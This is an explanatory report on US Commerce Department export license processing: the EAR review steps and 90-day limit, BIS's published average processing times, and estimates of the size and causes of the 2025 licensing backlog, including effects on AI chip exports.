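# US export license processing times and the 2025 licensing backlog

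## How is an export license application decided, and how long may it take?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use items, which are products, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Examples include radars and advanced semiconductors, including the processors that train and run AI models. BIS also handles some less sensitive military goods, certain firearms and commercial satellite items. A company may need a BIS license before it sends a controlled item abroad, and the time BIS takes to decide has drawn complaints. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* gives an average of 38 days for fiscal year (FY) 2023, which ran from October 2022 through September 2023. For calendar year 2025, when press reports described thousands of stalled applications, BIS gave an average of 62 days. To judge either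 average, a reader needs to know what BIS must do with an application and how long the rules allow.

Those rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS writes. Congress gave them their current legal basis in August 2018 with the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). The act is still the legal basis for the bureau's main powers, according to BIS's November 2026 rule, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*.

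Most US exports don't need a license. Whether one is required depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Basic commercial goods generally don't need one unless they are going to an embargoed or sanctioned destination, or to a prohibited user or use, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Sales to a company on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties seen as security risks, generally do need one. BIS reported that US companies shipped $8.5 billion of goods under a BIS license in FY 2023, or 0.4% of all US exports. Another $18.2 billion (0.9%) went out under license exceptions, which are standing permissions to export without applying for a license.

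These figures are the values of goods shipped, and the values on license applications can be far larger. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2022* shows that the bureau approved applications worth $38.6 billion that included missile-technology items in FY 2022. Shipments under all BIS licenses came to $7.7 billion that year. Licensed goods may ship later, in part, or never, so the dollar value of pending applications is not the same as lost revenue.

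Licensing officers decided 189,814 applications from FY 2018 through FY 2022, according to the Commerce Department's inspector general (Commerce OIG, 2024). About one in eight (24,048) was for China.

### From registration to decision

Section 750.4 of the EAR, in BIS's *Part 750*, sets out the procedure. The processing clock starts at registration, when BIS enters the application into its electronic processing system. If defects in the form prevent registration and BIS cannot reach the applicant, it returns the application without starting the clock.

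BIS then has nine days for a first review. It checks that the exporter has classified the item correctly and asks for anything missing. Within those nine days, it should return the application if no license is needed, approve it, give notice that it intends to deny it, or refer it to other agencies.

After referral, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State review the application alongside BIS. Defense is mainly concerned with national security and regional stability, and Energy with nuclear proliferation. State considers a wider range of issues, including missile technology, crime control and sanctions. Any of the three can tell BIS that it does not need to see a given type of application. Otherwise, each department has 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or denial. A recommendation to deny must cite both a statutory and a regulatory basis, and a department that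 sends no properly supported recommendation in time counts as having no objection. On paper, then, a department cannot delay an application by failing to respond, and an undisputed case should be back with BIS by day 39.

BIS approves an application, denies it or returns it without action. It usually returns an application because something is missing or no license is needed. Of the 37,943 applications closed in FY 2023, BIS approved 85%, returned 13% and denied 2%. Denial takes extra time because the applicant has 20 days to respond to the notice of intent to deny, and the denial becomes final on the 45th day unless BIS changes its decision.

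When the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, which has members from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. The Secretary of Commerce appoints its chair, who weighs the recommendations and decides alone. A department that objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where officials at assistant-secretary level vote. Further appeals go to the Export Administration Review Board, made up of the department heads, and finally to the President. Each stage has its own deadline, and together with the earlier steps these add up to 90 days.

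| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First review by BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations from Defense, Energy and State | 30 | 39 |
| Decision by the Operating Committee's chair | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal to the Advisory Committee | 5 | 58 |
| Vote of the Advisory Committee | 11 | 69 |
| Time to appeal to the Review Board | 5 | 74 |
| Vote of the Review Board | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

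Few cases are escalated. BIS reported that the Operating Committee reviewed 446 cases in FY 2022, of which 33 went on to the Advisory Committee, and 614 in FY 2023, of which 45 went on. Disputed cases therefore rose 38% in FY 2023, while the number of closed applications fell 7%. The Operating Committee's caseload still equaled only about 1.6% of the applications closed that year.

### The 90-day limit

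The overall limit dates from December 1995, when Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), set out the current procedure. BIS must resolve each application, or refer it to the President, within 90 calendar days of registration. In a message about the order, Clinton described both this deadline and the other agencies' right to review any application they choose.

BIS can meet the 90-day limit by either deciding an application or referring it to the President, who has no deadline. The limit applies to each application separately, so an average below 90 days doesn't show that BIS is meeting it. The 90 days include time to escalate a dispute to the highest level, so an undisputed application that takes 85 days is within the limit but has exceeded the time allowed for the steps that apply to it.

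The 90-day figure comes from Clinton's order and BIS's own regulation, so the term "statutory benchmark" in BIS's FY 2025 report is not quite right. ECRA, as codified, requires a procedure that produces decisions "in an expeditious manner". Otherwise, Congress only expressed views. In nonbinding passages headed "Sense of Congress", it endorsed the procedures in Clinton's order and urged the Secretary of Commerce to make best efforts to handle applications generally within 30 days.

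Not every day counts toward the 90. Under the rules in BIS's regulation, the clock stops in these situations:

- The applicant agrees to a delay, for instance while it answers questions, considers proposed conditions or negotiates changes after a notice of intent to deny.
- A reviewing department has asked for missing information and has not yet received it.
- US officials are running a pre-license check on the foreign recipient. They must request the check within five days of deciding that they need it and report their analysis within five days.
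- The State Department is seeking a foreign government's assurance about how the buyer will use the item, again with short deadlines for the American side.
- An international arrangement requires consultation with another government before approval.
- A multilateral export control regime has to review the application.
- Congress must have advance notice. This takes 30 days for certain sensitive exports to Iran, North Korea and Syria, and a separate notification rule covers some other exports.
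- A satellite launch needs technology-control plans that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency have approved.

The list does not include government shutdowns or policy holds, which are delays that occur because officials have not settled their policy. Days lost to either count in full.

An application can take far more calendar days than the official count records, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose BIS registers an application on March 5, 2024, so the 90th calendar day is June 3. BIS refers it to the three departments on March 14, day 9. On March 21, Defense asks for details about the end user, which the exporter has to get from its foreign customer. Defense receives them on April 30, and those 40 days do not count. On May 8, the reviewers decide they need a pre-license check, and BIS requests it the same day. The analysis, finished within five days of the results, reaches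 licensing officials on June 17, and those 40 days do not count either. All three departments recommend approval on July 2, and BIS issues the license the same day. The exporter has waited 119 calendar days, but only 39 count, and nobody has missed a deadline. If the departments had disagreed and escalated the case to the President, it could lawfully have reached him as late as August 22, 170 days after registration.

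Returning an application without action has a stronger effect, because a resubmitted application counts as a new one and the clock restarts. If BIS returns a case on day 60 and the exporter files again, the company could wait a total of 150 days for an answer, plus the time it needed to fix the form, without either application passing the limit.

### What an applicant can do about an overdue case

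Nothing happens automatically if an application is still undecided on day 91. A department that fails to answer loses its chance to object, but an overdue application is not approved by default.

The courts also offer exporters little help with delays. Clinton wrote into the order that it is only for the internal management of the executive branch and creates no right enforceable against the government. The U.S. Code exempts export control functions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections on judicial review, which people ordinarily use to sue an agency for unreasonable delay. An exporter can appeal a denial within 45 days of its becoming final, but cannot appeal while the application is still undecided.

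Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, an exporter whose application was overdue could once petition the Secretary of Commerce. If the Secretary did not correct the problem and notify the exporter within 20 days, the exporter could ask a federal district court to order compliance, according to the former text of the U.S. Code. Every three months, the Secretary also had to send Congress a list of applications that had passed their deadlines, including those still pending, with the value, destination and dates of each. Congress repealed these sections on August 13, 2018, in the same law that created ECRA, according to the U.S. Code. The repeal may have made little practical difference, because the 1979 act had already lapsed, with the controls continuing under emergency powers, and it is doubtful that an exporter could have relied on the remedy during a lapse.

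### Where review loses time in ordinary years

Some delay comes from how the departments share files, rather than from hard cases or unsettled policy. GAO interviewed officials at all four departments between February 2024 and June 2025 and found that reviewers do not work from a common file. BIS processes applications in its own unclassified system, CUESS, and refers them to the other departments through USXPORTS, a classified Defense Department system. Supporting documents may be on a separate classified SharePoint site that only a limited number of Defense and Energy staff can open, and new users have to apply for access.

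The documents on that site include BIS's reports on whether a foreign buyer is what it claims to be, which reviewers often want to know. BIS does not upload these reports to USXPORTS. Energy officials told GAO that they therefore do not always know that a report exists, and that searching several systems takes time. By BIS's count, its unit that researches foreign parties supplied information on 629 applications in FY 2023, so the problem probably affects a minority of cases, though likely the more sensitive ones.

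Reviewing officials told GAO that they had at times recommended denying an application to start the dispute process, because everyone involved gets more information once a case is in dispute. They acknowledged that this can waste resources and lengthen processing. Under the regulation's timetable, a dispute can add up to 14 days at the Operating Committee alone. GAO did not count these recommendations or estimate the delay they caused, so it is unclear how many of the 614 disputes in FY 2023 were real disagreements about an export.

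Agencies have also disagreed over license conditions. Defense officials identified seven licenses from which BIS, without consulting the department that wanted them, had removed conditions the Operating Committee had already agreed to. BIS replied that it had removed conditions from five of the seven because they were redundant or did not apply to the transaction. It told GAO that since 2023 it has sent such conditions to the dispute process instead of removing them, and acknowledged that this lengthens processing times.

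Commerce accepted GAO's recommendations, which included giving the other departments access to all relevant information and agreeing with them on written guidance for license conditions. The departments may still not have a common file for some time. BIS requested $3.5 million in its 2025 budget to begin modernizing its systems, but its officials said that any new information-sharing functions in USXPORTS would be up to the Defense Department.

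## How long have licenses taken, by the official figures?

BIS's average processing time rose from 23 days in FY 2020 to 62 days in calendar year 2025. Most of the rise came in two jumps, from 26 to 37 days in FY 2022 and from 38 days in FY 2023 to 60 in calendar year 2024. The second jump, the largest in the published figures, came before the change of administration in January 2025.

The figures for 2024 and 2025 in the table below come from BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*, and those for FY 2022 and FY 2023 come from BIS's reports for those years. The FY 2020 and FY 2021 figures come from two summaries of BIS data by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Export enforcement measures on the rise* and *Export enforcement measures see big jump*. The firm also wrote that the FY 2020 count was 10.8% above the previous year's, which implies about 34,200 for FY 2019.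 The FY 2013 count comes from GAO. The rounded figures for 2010 and 2014 come from Export Law Blog, which took them from a BIS statistical analysis. The oldest figures come from BIS's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002* and, for FY 1999, from the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called.

| Period | Applications closed | Average days |
|---|---|---|
| FY 1999 | 12,598 | 40 |
| FY 2001 | – | 40 |
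| FY 2002 | 10,767 | 39 |
| 2010 | about 22,000 | 31 |
| FY 2013 | 24,782 | – |
| 2014 | about 31,000 | 23 |
| FY 2019 | about 34,200 | – |
| FY 2020 | 37,895 | 23 |
| FY 2021 | 41,446 | 26 |
| FY 2022 | 40,765 | 37 |
| FY 2023 | 37,943 | 38 |
| Calendar 2024 | not published | 60 |
| Calendar 2025 | about 30,500 | 62 |

BIS took an average of 38 days to process a license application in FY 2023, which is now the usual baseline for complaints about delay. That was close to the averages of two decades earlier, but the comparison is rough because about half of the applications BIS closed in FY 2023 were for military, space and firearms items that the State Department used to control.

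The number of applications does not explain the recent rise in processing times. BIS closed the most applications in FY 2021, at 26 days each, and about 26% fewer in 2025, at 62 days each. A loss of funded positions before 2025 does not explain the rise either, since GAO counted 217 on the licensing side of the bureau in FY 2013 and 218 in FY 2024. The cases may have become harder. BIS told GAO that its workload had grown because of new controls on Russia, closer scrutiny of exports to China and the transfer of firearms from the State Department.

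BIS also does not say in its annual reports whether the average includes days on which the 90-day clock is stopped. Its country reports give averages in calendar days, which suggests that it does. If so, BIS is comparing a 62-day average that includes those days with a 90-day limit that excludes them.

### The jump in 2024

BIS switched its averages from fiscal to calendar years after FY 2023, which ended in September 2023. The next average starts in January 2024, so no published average covers the three months in between. Processing may have slowed sharply in those months or during 2024, but either way the slowdown happened under the Biden administration.

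The switch also affects the 2025 figure. The 43-day government shutdown, which BIS blamed for slower reviews, began on October 1, 2025, the first day of FY 2026, so an average for FY 2025 would have left it out. If BIS closed applications at an even pace outside the shutdown, and each one closed afterward had lost the full 43 days, the shutdown added about six days to the calendar-year average. Without those six days, the 2025 figure would have been slightly below 2024's.

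By the official figures, licenses took 38 days in 2023, 60 in 2024 and 62 in 2025, so nearly all of the increase came in 2024. Critics of the current administration's licensing record often leave that year out. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) compares the 2025 figure with the 2023 one, as does a letter to BIS dated July 27, 2026, on the Senate Banking Committee's website.

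The 60-day figure needs some caution. BIS first published it under the Trump administration, in a report where it accused the previous administration of "rubber-stamping" applications, and used it to argue that processing times in 2025 were about the same as the year before. BIS did not say how many applications it closed in 2024 or explain the jump.

No independent figure for 2024 seems to exist. GAO's June 2025 audit covers funding and staffing through FY 2024, but its BIS workload table stops at FY 2023. In August 2025, a report carried by Marine Link still described the FY 2023 average as the most recent available. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (Transport Topics, April 2026) noted that BIS had not yet published a report for 2024 or 2025. BIS does not appear to have issued a separate FY 2024 report since.

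### Which applications take longest

BIS processes applications much faster when it decides them alone than when it refers them to other departments. In FY 2002, it referred 86% of applications for interagency review, and these took 44 days on average, compared with 11 days for the rest. The licensing sections of the FY 2022, FY 2023 and FY 2025 reports do not give this split, so it is unclear whether the later increases came from more referrals or slower reviews.

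Destination affects processing times at least as much. BIS's *Analysis of U.S. Trade with the United Kingdom, 2022* gives an average of 22 days for applications involving the UK that year. The average was 24 days for Taiwan, according to *Analysis of U.S. Trade with Taiwan, 2022*, and 37 days for India, according to BIS's report on that country.

License applications for China took about twice as long as the average. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, told a House committee in February 2023 that they had averaged about 77 days, compared with about 40 for all cases, David Shepardson reported for Reuters. Thea Rozman Kendler, another senior BIS official, later gave 2022 averages of about 90 days for China and 43 for all cases, according to UrduPoint's *US Reviewed 5,064 Export, Reexport License Applications On China In 2022*.

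Neither official's figure for all cases matches the 37 days in BIS's annual report for FY 2022. The 40 days in Estevez's testimony also refers to the 2022 budget year, according to China Economic Review's *70% approval rate for US-China export licenses in 2022*, so a difference in period does not explain the gap. He may have rounded the number or used a somewhat different set of cases. BIS has not explained the difference.

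Rozman Kendler's 43-day average probably refers to calendar 2022, which drops the last quarter of 2021 from the fiscal year and adds the last quarter of 2022. If each quarter had the same number of cases, the added quarter's average would have to be 24 days longer than the dropped quarter's to raise the yearly average from 37 to 43 days. That is possible, since processing times were rising, but it is a large difference for a single quarter.

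Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gave a still higher average, 79 days for FY 2022, in a guide to interpreting BIS data, but did not specify which applications it covered. It cannot be the average for all applications, which was about half that. The guide is about China, and its worldwide total of 39,045 applications matches the one in BIS's UK report for calendar 2022. The 79 days are therefore most likely BIS's average for China in calendar 2022, which CSET labeled as a fiscal year. This does not explain why Rozman Kendler's figure was 90 days.

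Chinese cases raised the overall average only moderately, because they were about 13% of the total in 2022. Based on Rozman Kendler's figures, all other cases averaged about 36 days, so Chinese cases added about seven days to the overall average of 43.

The same figures make it unlikely that Chinese cases alone produced the 60-day average of 2024. If processing times had stayed at their 2022 levels, China's share of applications would have had to rise from 13% to 44%. If its share had stayed the same and only Chinese cases had slowed, they would have had to average about 220 days. Applications for other countries probably slowed too. There is some evidence of this for early 2025. Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association reported an average of 76 days for chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK, according to Transport Topics. That average covers only chips, so it is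 not directly comparable with the UK's 22 days in 2022.

Processing time also depends on the product. CSET points out that officials can quickly approve items of low sensitivity but rarely approve the most sensitive ones. BIS does not publish licensing data by level of sensitivity, so an exporter of advanced chips learns little from an average that also covers aircraft parts for close allies.

### Applications still pending

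BIS calculates its average processing time from closed applications only, so it leaves out pending applications, however old they are.

In a hypothetical case, exporters register 100 applications on the same day. BIS closes 80 after 40 days and the other 20 after 365 days. Until those 20 close, the average processing time is 40 days because it counts only closed applications. It then rises to (80 × 40 + 20 × 365) ÷ 100 = 105 days.

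The increase also appears a year late. Suppose that in the second year BIS closes the 20 old applications along with 80 new ones that took 40 days each. The published average then rises from 40 days in the first year to 105 in the second, although the hold ended as the second year began. The average generally understates current delays while a backlog is growing and overstates them while BIS is clearing it.

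If the number of pending applications grew during 2025, the 62-day average understates how long exporters who applied that year will have waited. The size of the error depends on how many applications were pending and how long they take. For example, adding 3,000 applications that each took 200 days would raise the average from 62 to about 74 days. The 2024 average of 60 days could also be too high or too low, because BIS may have closed many old cases that year or left many open.

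Three other figures would help, and they answer different questions:

- **The median** is the wait of the application in the middle of the range. A few very long cases barely affect it, so it is a better guide to the typical wait. But in the example it is 40 days both before and after the 20 held cases close, so it would not have revealed the hold.
- **The age of pending applications** would have revealed it. On day 200 of the example, 20 applications are 200 days old.
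- **The share of applications past 90 days**, including pending ones, would have been 20% from day 91 onward. To test compliance with the 90-day limit, BIS would also have to subtract days on which the clock was stopped.

BIS gives none of these in the licensing section of its FY 2025 report. It also leaves out how many applications it approved, denied or returned without action, which it included in its FY 2022 and FY 2023 reports. Returning more applications can lower the average processing time, because the count starts over when an applicant refiles. The share returned stayed between 10.8% and 13% from FY 2020 through FY 2023, too steady to have distorted the average much, but there is no way to check this for 2024 and 2025.

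BIS has published more detail in the past. It released country reports for 2022 and used to issue a yearly statistical analysis of licensing. BIS's archived *Licensing Analysis* page lists editions of the yearly analysis up to 2019.

### What BIS has to report

The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Commerce to report to Congress by December 31 each year on the preceding fiscal year, including "a description of licensing processing times". It does not specify which statistics the description must contain, and BIS has generally given a single average.

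BIS has also missed the deadline. The FY 2024 report was due on December 31, 2024, about three weeks before the Biden administration left office. The FY 2025 report was due a year later, but it mentions an indictment from March 2026. BIS seems to have released it between April 2026, when Transport Topics noted that it was missing, and July 27, when the letter to BIS cited the 62-day average.

Congress added a second annual report in August 2025, through the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025). Its first edition was due by August 2026, if funds were available. The report goes to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, and lists individual applications with the exporter, item, end user, estimated value, submission date and decision.

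The report will not fill the gaps in the official average. It covers only applications to export to companies that are in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and are also on either the Entity List or the Military End-User List, a separate list of foreign parties with military ties. It must give the date each application was submitted but need not give the date it was decided, so Congress cannot calculate processing times from the required data. Everything in the report except aggregate statistics is exempt from public disclosure, and the act does not say what those statistics must include.

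The act could even slow some applications. In Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer*, the trade lawyer Luciano Racco predicted that the applications it covers would take longer to process because BIS would expect Congress to scrutinize them.

The *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in April 2026, would require BIS to give Congress average and median processing times every quarter, broken down by country and type of item. BIS would also have to report, with reasons, how many applications were on hold and how many had been pending for 90 days or more. It would measure processing time in calendar days from the exporter's first submission until BIS communicates its decision, which would make clear that the figures include time when the processing clock is stopped. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44–0 on April 22, 2026, to send the bill to the full House, according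 to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. The bill would not require BIS to make the quarterly figures public, but it would require GAO to audit the licensing process and post its findings online.

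## How large was the 2025 backlog, and what caused it?

BIS has not published the number of applications pending at any point in 2025, so every estimate of the backlog is indirect. The few available figures suggest that the number of pending applications grew by roughly 4,000 that year, with a wide margin of error. Exporters first reported a stoppage in February 2025, when BIS put many new applications on hold without announcing it.

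### From the February hold to Bloomberg's investigation

BIS licensing officers confirmed that they had orders to "hold without action" all new applications filed after February 5, according to Buchanan's *Department of Commerce Pauses Processing of All New Export License Applications*, a law firm's notice to clients. An official told the firm that BIS might still process some urgent cases and that the pause had no expected end date.

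The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) gave its members a milder account. In a message quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review*, it wrote that there was no "formal hold", but that James Rockas, then the acting head of BIS, had asked to review licenses and officers had put some on hold in the meantime. These holds affected exporters in the same way a formal hold would have.

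BIS resumed some licensing work in late February. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) reports that the bureau's online status portal showed some held applications had moved to interagency review. BIS had approved at least one license by February 25, but lawyers believed it was still holding sensitive cases, such as those involving advanced technology for China. BIS reinstated the pause in late March, shortly after Jeffrey Kessler took over as under secretary, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Preparing for Tighter China Restrictions, Penalties as Questions Surround BIS Policy* (2025).

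In June, BIS official Tim Mooney responded to complaints by telling an industry advisory committee that licenses were moving but some were taking "a little bit longer", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still 'Discussing' Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times* (2025). One committee member replied that they had not seen a license come out since January.

The backlog became widely known on August 1, 2025, through a Reuters story that Maritime Professional ran as *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals*. Three of its claims have often been repeated, and each had a different basis:

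- **"Thousands" of applications in limbo** came from two unnamed sources.
- **The "lengthiest" backlog in more than three decades** came from one unnamed US official. It is unclear whether the official meant the number of applications or the time they had waited. The 62-day average for 2025 is the highest in the figures available, but those go back only to FY 1999.
- **"Billions of dollars"** referred to Nvidia's AI chip orders from China. Sean Stein, president of the US-China Business Council, also used "billions" for applications to export chipmaking equipment. Neither figure was a measured total for the backlog.

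Reuters also reported that BIS was still approving some licenses, especially for allied countries. The Commerce Department did not respond to its questions.

The 43-day government shutdown began two months later. On April 10, 2026, Bloomberg published *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck*, which Transport Topics reprinted. The investigation drew on more than 20 unnamed people, who blamed departures, closer control by top officials and a lack of policy direction. The department's spokespeople declined to comment, so much of the government's side comes from one unnamed person familiar with the bureau's operations, who denied that tighter control had caused a backlog.

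### How many applications?

Two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg that BIS closed about 25% fewer applications in 2025 than in 2024, and a person familiar with operations said that new applications fell by 15%.

BIS closed about 30,500 applications in 2025, 25% fewer than the roughly 40,700 it closed in 2024 (30,500 ÷ 0.75). If it also received 40,700 applications in 2024, a 15% fall means it received about 34,600 in 2025 (40,700 × 0.85). The number of pending applications would then have grown by about 4,100 in 2025 (34,600 − 30,500).

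The result depends heavily on the inputs. The two percentages come from different people, at least one of them is rounded, and nobody has published the number of applications received in 2024. Small changes make a large difference:

| Assumption | Growth in pending applications, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Closed applications fell 25%; 2024 in balance | 4,100 |
| Closed applications fell 23%; 2024 in balance | 3,200 |
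| Closed applications fell 27%; 2024 in balance | 5,000 |
| Fell 25%; BIS received 5% more than it closed in 2024 | 5,800 |
| Fell 25%; BIS received 5% fewer than it closed in 2024 | 2,300 |

Processing times rose sharply in 2024, which makes it more likely that applications were already piling up that year. That would support the higher estimates.

The bureau normally has thousands of applications pending. When applications arrive and close at a steady rate, the number pending equals the number arriving each day times the average processing time in days. In FY 2023, about 104 applications arrived each day and took an average of 38 days, so roughly 4,000 were pending at any moment. Growth of 4,100 in 2025 would be about as many as the bureau's total pending applications in FY 2023.

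This check covers the whole year, so it cannot confirm Reuters's August report. By the same figures, exporters filed about 95 applications a day in 2025. If BIS had closed none during the 43-day shutdown and never caught up, the shutdown alone would have added about 4,100 applications to the backlog, as many as the estimate for the full year. The true effect was probably smaller, because BIS reported only that the shutdown slowed reviews, and it had seven weeks afterward to recover. The February hold could also have produced a large backlog quickly, since a complete stop from February 5 to February 25 would have put BIS about 1,900 applications behind.

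No later count of pending applications seems to be public. In a July 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked BIS to compare the applications it had received with those it had processed, and to respond by August 12. That comparison would replace most of this guesswork. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released some application data in November 2026, but only for Nvidia and AMD chips bound for China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

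### How much money?

The dollar value of the backlog is even less certain than the number of applications. The value on an application covers everything the exporter might ship under the license, which generally lasts four years. BIS may also deny the application. If two suppliers competing for the same order both apply, the sale counts twice.

In August 2025, Applied Materials, the largest US maker of chipmaking equipment, told investors that it had a "large backlog of pending export license applications" and assumed that BIS would approve none of them in the next quarter. This was one of the main reasons for its weaker outlook, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Firm Projects Continued BIS Export Licensing Delays* (2025). The company also expected lower sales in China because customers there had bought so much in 2023 and 2024, so licensing accounts for only part of the expected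 decline.

### Why industry figures are so much higher than 62 days

Companies have reported much longer waits than the official average. These reports come from the SIA's data and two surveys, one by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and one by the US-China Business Council.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Calendar 2025 | All closed applications | Average of 62 days |
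| SIA | First half of 2025 | Members' licenses for chip exports to allies | Average of 76 days |
| CSIS | January–March 2026 | Each firm's own average | 56% of firms above 180 days |
| US-China Business Council | July 2026 | Each firm's pending applications | 31% of firms had some pending for one to two years |

The SIA collected its data from dozens of members, including Intel and AMD. Bloomberg did not report how many licenses the 76-day average covers. The person familiar with BIS's operations replied that chip exports to allies need a license only if the chip could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. If so, the average describes unusually sensitive cases, and most chip sales to allies involve no wait for a license.

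CSIS distributed its survey through the SIA and two other industry associations. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* gives results for 31 firms, about two-thirds of them in the semiconductor industry and nearly all large. A third of the firms that answered the question on review times reported averages of 300 days or more, while 22% reported averages within 90 days. The percentages are consistent with 27 answers, so the headline 56% probably represents 15 firms. CSIS warns that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond and that it could not verify any of the answers.

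CSIS also lists "billions of dollars" in affected exports among its key findings, but this depends on one firm that reported $6.5 billion. That is about three-quarters of the value of all goods shipped under BIS licenses in FY 2023. CSIS calls the figure an extreme outlier that may reflect the firm's whole product line. The next-largest answers were $600 million, $160 million and $100 million. The published percentages are consistent with 17 firms having given a value. If that is the number, the other 16 together reported at most about $1.4 billion.

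The US-China Business Council surveyed companies with an interest in the Chinese market, where reviews were already slow. Sarah Zheng reports for the council that 66% of companies had had licenses pending for at least three months, while 56% said comparable licenses used to take one to three months. Another finding was that 31% had licenses pending for one to two years, but this figure would include a company with one old application and fifty quick approvals. Some of those applications may date from the second half of 2024, before the change of administration.

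These results can be correct alongside an official average of 62 days. BIS counts every closed application equally, including routine exports to close allies, whereas the two surveys count every firm equally and mostly reached firms with difficult cases. If one in ten of the applications BIS closed in 2025 took 240 days and the rest took 42, the average would be 62 days, but about 3,000 applications would have taken eight months, not counting those still pending.

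### What caused the delays

The February hold is the best-documented cause. BIS staff confirmed it to Buchanan and several trade lawyers, and Bloomberg examined photos of a licensing officer's written procedures that showed the pause in effect in March 2025. The government has never publicly explained it. According to people familiar with his remarks, Kessler told a staff meeting in February 2026 that there was no pause and that the bureau's statistics showed no change in the number of licenses issued. The person familiar with operations called that account of the meeting false, so it is disputed whether Kessler made the denial. BIS's own figures show that it closed about 20% fewer applications in 2025 than in FY 2023.

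Closer control by political appointees could explain why firms were still waiting a year later, which a hold of a few weeks does not. According to Export Compliance Daily, a former senior official wrote to senators in February 2025 that staff were printing out applications the departments already agreed on so that Rockas could decide them personally. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler later insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded to make the final decision. Earlier under secretaries rarely weighed in on individual applications.

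The volume alone makes this a likely bottleneck. BIS closed about 120 applications per working day in 2025, and at four minutes each, one person would need eight hours to read a day's worth. But Kessler reportedly has software that speeds up these checks, and he may look closely at only a few. The person familiar with operations denied the account of Lutnick's role and said tighter control had not caused a backlog, but did not deny that control had tightened. The White House described the bureau's approach as "nimble and hands-on" and said the days of rubber-stamping were over.

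BIS makes the same argument in its FY 2025 report. It granted only 16 new licenses to companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under the Biden administration. Stricter review can take longer, but it does not by itself explain why applications stay undecided, because BIS can close an application by denying the license if it objects to the export.

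For China, unsettled policy is the more likely explanation. Several firms told CSIS that BIS seemed to be holding their China applications at the final approval stage until its leadership gave guidance. Firms with China as a main market reported a median review time of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the others, although the second group had only seven firms. In May 2025, BIS was also suspending and revoking existing licenses for China, covering items such as chip-design software, according to two people cited in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports, With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025).

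Policy holds on China cannot fully explain the backlog, since 135 days is also far above the official average. A Florida trade consultant told Reuters about delays for sensors, radars and sonar going to Latin America and elsewhere. The consultant had also received four denials in one day for chipmaking equipment bound for China, so BIS was deciding at least some China cases.

Flat staffing made it harder to catch up. Export Administration, the part of BIS that handles licensing and writes the rules, had almost the same number of funded positions in FY 2024 (218) as in FY 2013. According to GAO, closed applications per position rose 53%, from about 114 in FY 2013 to 174 in FY 2023. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. But flat staffing alone cannot explain the backlog, since the bureau processed applications much faster in FY 2021, when it had even more of them.

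The departures that followed are a stronger explanation. Bloomberg found from LinkedIn profiles, the bureau's website and interviews that nearly a fifth of the 218 had left by April 2026, including at least 15 licensing officers. Closed applications fell by a similar proportion from FY 2023 to FY 2025, but the match is partly a coincidence, because people left over more than a year and some did not work on licenses. Most of the departures probably came after the February hold, so they help explain why the backlog lasted rather than how it started. The person familiar with operations said that many of those who left were disgruntled employees who did not want to change how they worked, and that BIS aimed to have 100 more staff by July 2026. However, most of the bureau's new funding was for enforcement.

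The government's other two explanations, the shutdown and the fall in new applications, account for some of the drop in closed applications, but neither explains the backlog that Reuters reported in August. The shutdown had not yet begun, and fewer new applications should have made it easier to keep up. The delays may have caused part of the fall in applications, since several firms told CSIS they had stopped pursuing some sales because licensing had become too unpredictable.

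## Did the delays slow the spread of AI chips?

Slow review did little to keep AI chips from foreign buyers in the three best-known cases. By May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of about 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies. Six months later, about 600,000 Nvidia chips were reportedly in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them into mainland China, a delay that faster US licensing would not have ended.

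Four things can stop a shipment:

- **A license requirement.** If an export needs no license, BIS's processing time doesn't affect it.
- **A policy decision.** Officials may have decided against a type of export, or may not have decided yet.
- **Review time.** Officials are willing to approve the export, but the departments still have to check the buyer and agree on conditions.
- **Events after approval.** The buyer may cancel, the seller may be unable to meet the conditions, or the buyer's government may block the import.

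Outsiders have difficulty telling policy holds from slow reviews, because in both cases the exporter sees only a pending application. The dates of policy announcements help distinguish the two.

### Which AI chip exports needed a license in 2025

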